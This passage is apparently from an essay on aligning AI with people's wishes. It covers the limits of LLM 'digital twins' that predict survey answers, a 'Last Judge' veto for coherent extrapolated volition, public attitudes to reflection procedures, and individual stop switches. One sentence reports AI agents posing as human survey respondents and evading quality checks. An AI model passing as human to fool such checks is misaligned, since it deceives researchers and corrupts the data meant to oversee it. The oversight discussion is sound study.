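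The models had apparently learned what people say about each country, and gave much the same answer for everyone in it. They could barely predict which individuals within a country would answer differently. Even their country averages were less accurate than an average of the neighbouring countries' survey results. On some questions with a reversed scale, the models ranked the countries backwards until Wang's prompt stated what each end of the scale meant. An AI that made this mistake when predicting a vote could report the losing side as the winner.

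Both of Wang's models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the best current models would probably do better. More information about each person also helps in some studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, used answers from a long-running German survey to build a "digital twin" of each of 500 people, and tested the twins on 183 questions that weren't used to build them. The best accuracy, which includes partial credit for near misses, was 78.8%. On a scale from 1 to 7, that corresponds to an average miss of about 1.3 points. The best correlation between twins and people, which measures whether a twin's answers tend to be high when the person's are, was 0.59.

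High accuracy is easy to reach without knowing anything about a person, as Kinzinger and Hartmann show with results from an earlier study by Peng and colleagues:

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 62.9% |
| Its general knowledge of people | 73.4% |
| 14 demographic facts about the person | 74.6% |
| The person's answers to hundreds of questions | 74.8% |

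Predictions based on hundreds of answers were only 0.2 points better than those based on a few demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The correlation with individuals was about 0.2. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, likewise found that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured a particular person, and that most models stayed close to what is typical of the population. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, warn that comparing only the overall spread of answers can hide this failure. They propose giving a model someone's answers to one set of questions and having it predict that person's answers to another set.

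The most successful twins were built from long interviews. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that Park and colleagues gave a model two-hour interviews with each of 1,052 Americans. The model predicted participants' answers 83% as accurately as their own answers from two weeks earlier did, compared with 74% when it had only demographic facts. People change their answers, so measuring a model against their own consistency is fair. But a developer who interviews a thousand people for two hours each could use some of that time to ask them about the update directly.

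A model that predicts the typical person's answer well can still miss the few people who would refuse. In the building of 100 residents, a model that predicted "no objection" for everyone would be right 97% of the time but would miss all three people who were about to lose their belongings. Peng and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's on 94% of the outcomes they measured, so a predicted vote would tend to look more unanimous than a real one. A developer could use predictions to drop rules that nearly everyone will reject, without having to ask anyone, but predictions are much less useful for showing that nobody will object.

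Checking predictions against people may also become harder. Wang cites research in which AI agents passed as human survey respondents and evaded the standard quality checks. A developer who hires an online panel to verify an AI's predictions might then be comparing them with answers from other AIs.

### A final veto

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies far more heavily on prediction, because it requires predicting what people would want under conditions that have never existed. As a safeguard, he suggested a Last Judge, who would review the extrapolated result and could veto it before the AI acted on it. The veto would be a "stop" applied to a whole future, and the judge would have time to think before any harm occurred.

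Cederborg objects that a Last Judge does not remove the need to choose the AI's target well, since the safeguard might fail. Some figures show how much the target matters. Suppose a judge approves every good result and vetoes 90% of bad ones, and that after each veto the designers adjust the AI and try again:

| Share of results that are good | Good results approved, per 1,000 | Bad results approved, per 1,000 | Chance that an approved result is bad |
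|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 10 | 1% |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The judge makes a small risk very small if the target is well chosen, but if it is badly chosen, the designers will keep trying until the judge approves a result, probably by mistake. They could avoid this by giving up after the first veto, but by then they would have built a very powerful AI and might face less scrupulous competitors.

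The judge would have the same difficulties as any other person who says "stop". An entire future is also harder to inspect than a box of letters, and the judge would depend on the AI to describe it. A single judge has personal interests too. In Cederborg's example of a 51% majority that would quite like to see the other 49% suffer, a judge chosen at random would be more likely than not to like the result.

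### Whether people would accept an outcome they cannot foresee

CEV is a reflection procedure, a way of arriving at better values instead of locking in the ones people hold now. People have to agree to such a procedure before they know what it will recommend. Shortly before the release of ChatGPT, researchers surveyed 1,000 Americans about this. They described three future AI systems (a personal assistant, an adviser to government and a robot worker) and five ways of choosing each system's instructions, and asked respondents which way was right and which they would trust.

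Letting the company decide was unpopular throughout, and least popular when the question was about trust. Letting the system follow its users' values was fairly popular for the assistant, but not for the government adviser. The most popular option overall was for the AI to consider many possible outcomes and take the action it believed would be best for society. Options that involved reflection were generally more popular. In earlier surveys, the same researchers had found that people who disagreed about moral questions were often willing to let a process such as democracy settle them.

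This is encouraging for reflection procedures, but the wording probably helped. The survey described the AI as extremely wise and good at carrying out the intent of its instructions, and few people would object to "the best societal outcome" from such a system. The researchers needed five trial versions to find a description that participants understood. People may also accept a procedure because they each expect it to favour their side. The researchers make a similar point about religious believers of different faiths, who might all agree to let God settle a moral dispute because each expects God to agree with them. Even if their agreement was sincere, it wouldn't show how they would react to losing.

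A better test would ask people whether they still accepted the procedure after it had reached a conclusion they hated. A yes would show that they had accepted the procedure itself and not only the outcome they expected. People who answered no might well call for the procedure to stop when it reached a different outcome.

### Collective rules and individual stops

Bachmann and colleagues think people usually can't make complex collective decisions while an AI system is running, so they have to settle general principles beforehand. OpenAI similarly wants the public to influence its models' defaults, while users adjust the models' behaviour within limits. Combined with an individual right to refuse, these positions suggest a division of labour in which the population decides in advance what an assistant may do to anyone, and each person can stop what it is doing to her.

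The arrangement assigns each task to whoever can do it in time. The owner can judge her own letters without a national vote, and she doesn't need to detect a pattern across ten million homes. With a rule against discouraging visits to friends, the developer could test the assistant before release and would know what to do if it failed. A user who wanted more quiet evenings could still ask her own assistant to protect them. Users can also correct some of the rule's mistakes with the individual stop. For example, a user who wants a ghost story could switch off the instruction not to be scary.

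It works less well for people who have no switch. The update also takes up to four million evenings a month from the friends whom users would have visited. Some of these friends own the same assistant, but telling it to stop has no effect on anyone else's. A friend can't see what the user's assistant said, and will probably conclude that the user has lost interest. The visitor who wrote the letters has no switch either, nor do the people who will one day use software with a security flaw that both the programmer and the coding agent missed.

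These people may not have a say in the rules either. Huang and colleagues left out Americans who had not been following AI, and OpenAI included only people who could read English. Both had practical reasons, but an AI system can still affect someone who never uses one. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent those who can't take part, though they leave open how to identify them.

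A representative could vote for a rule on the friends' behalf, and a regulator with the necessary power could pause an update for them. But the regulator would first have to find out that visits had fallen. Each friend knows only that someone has stopped visiting, and if anyone has a record of all the missed visits, it is the developer.
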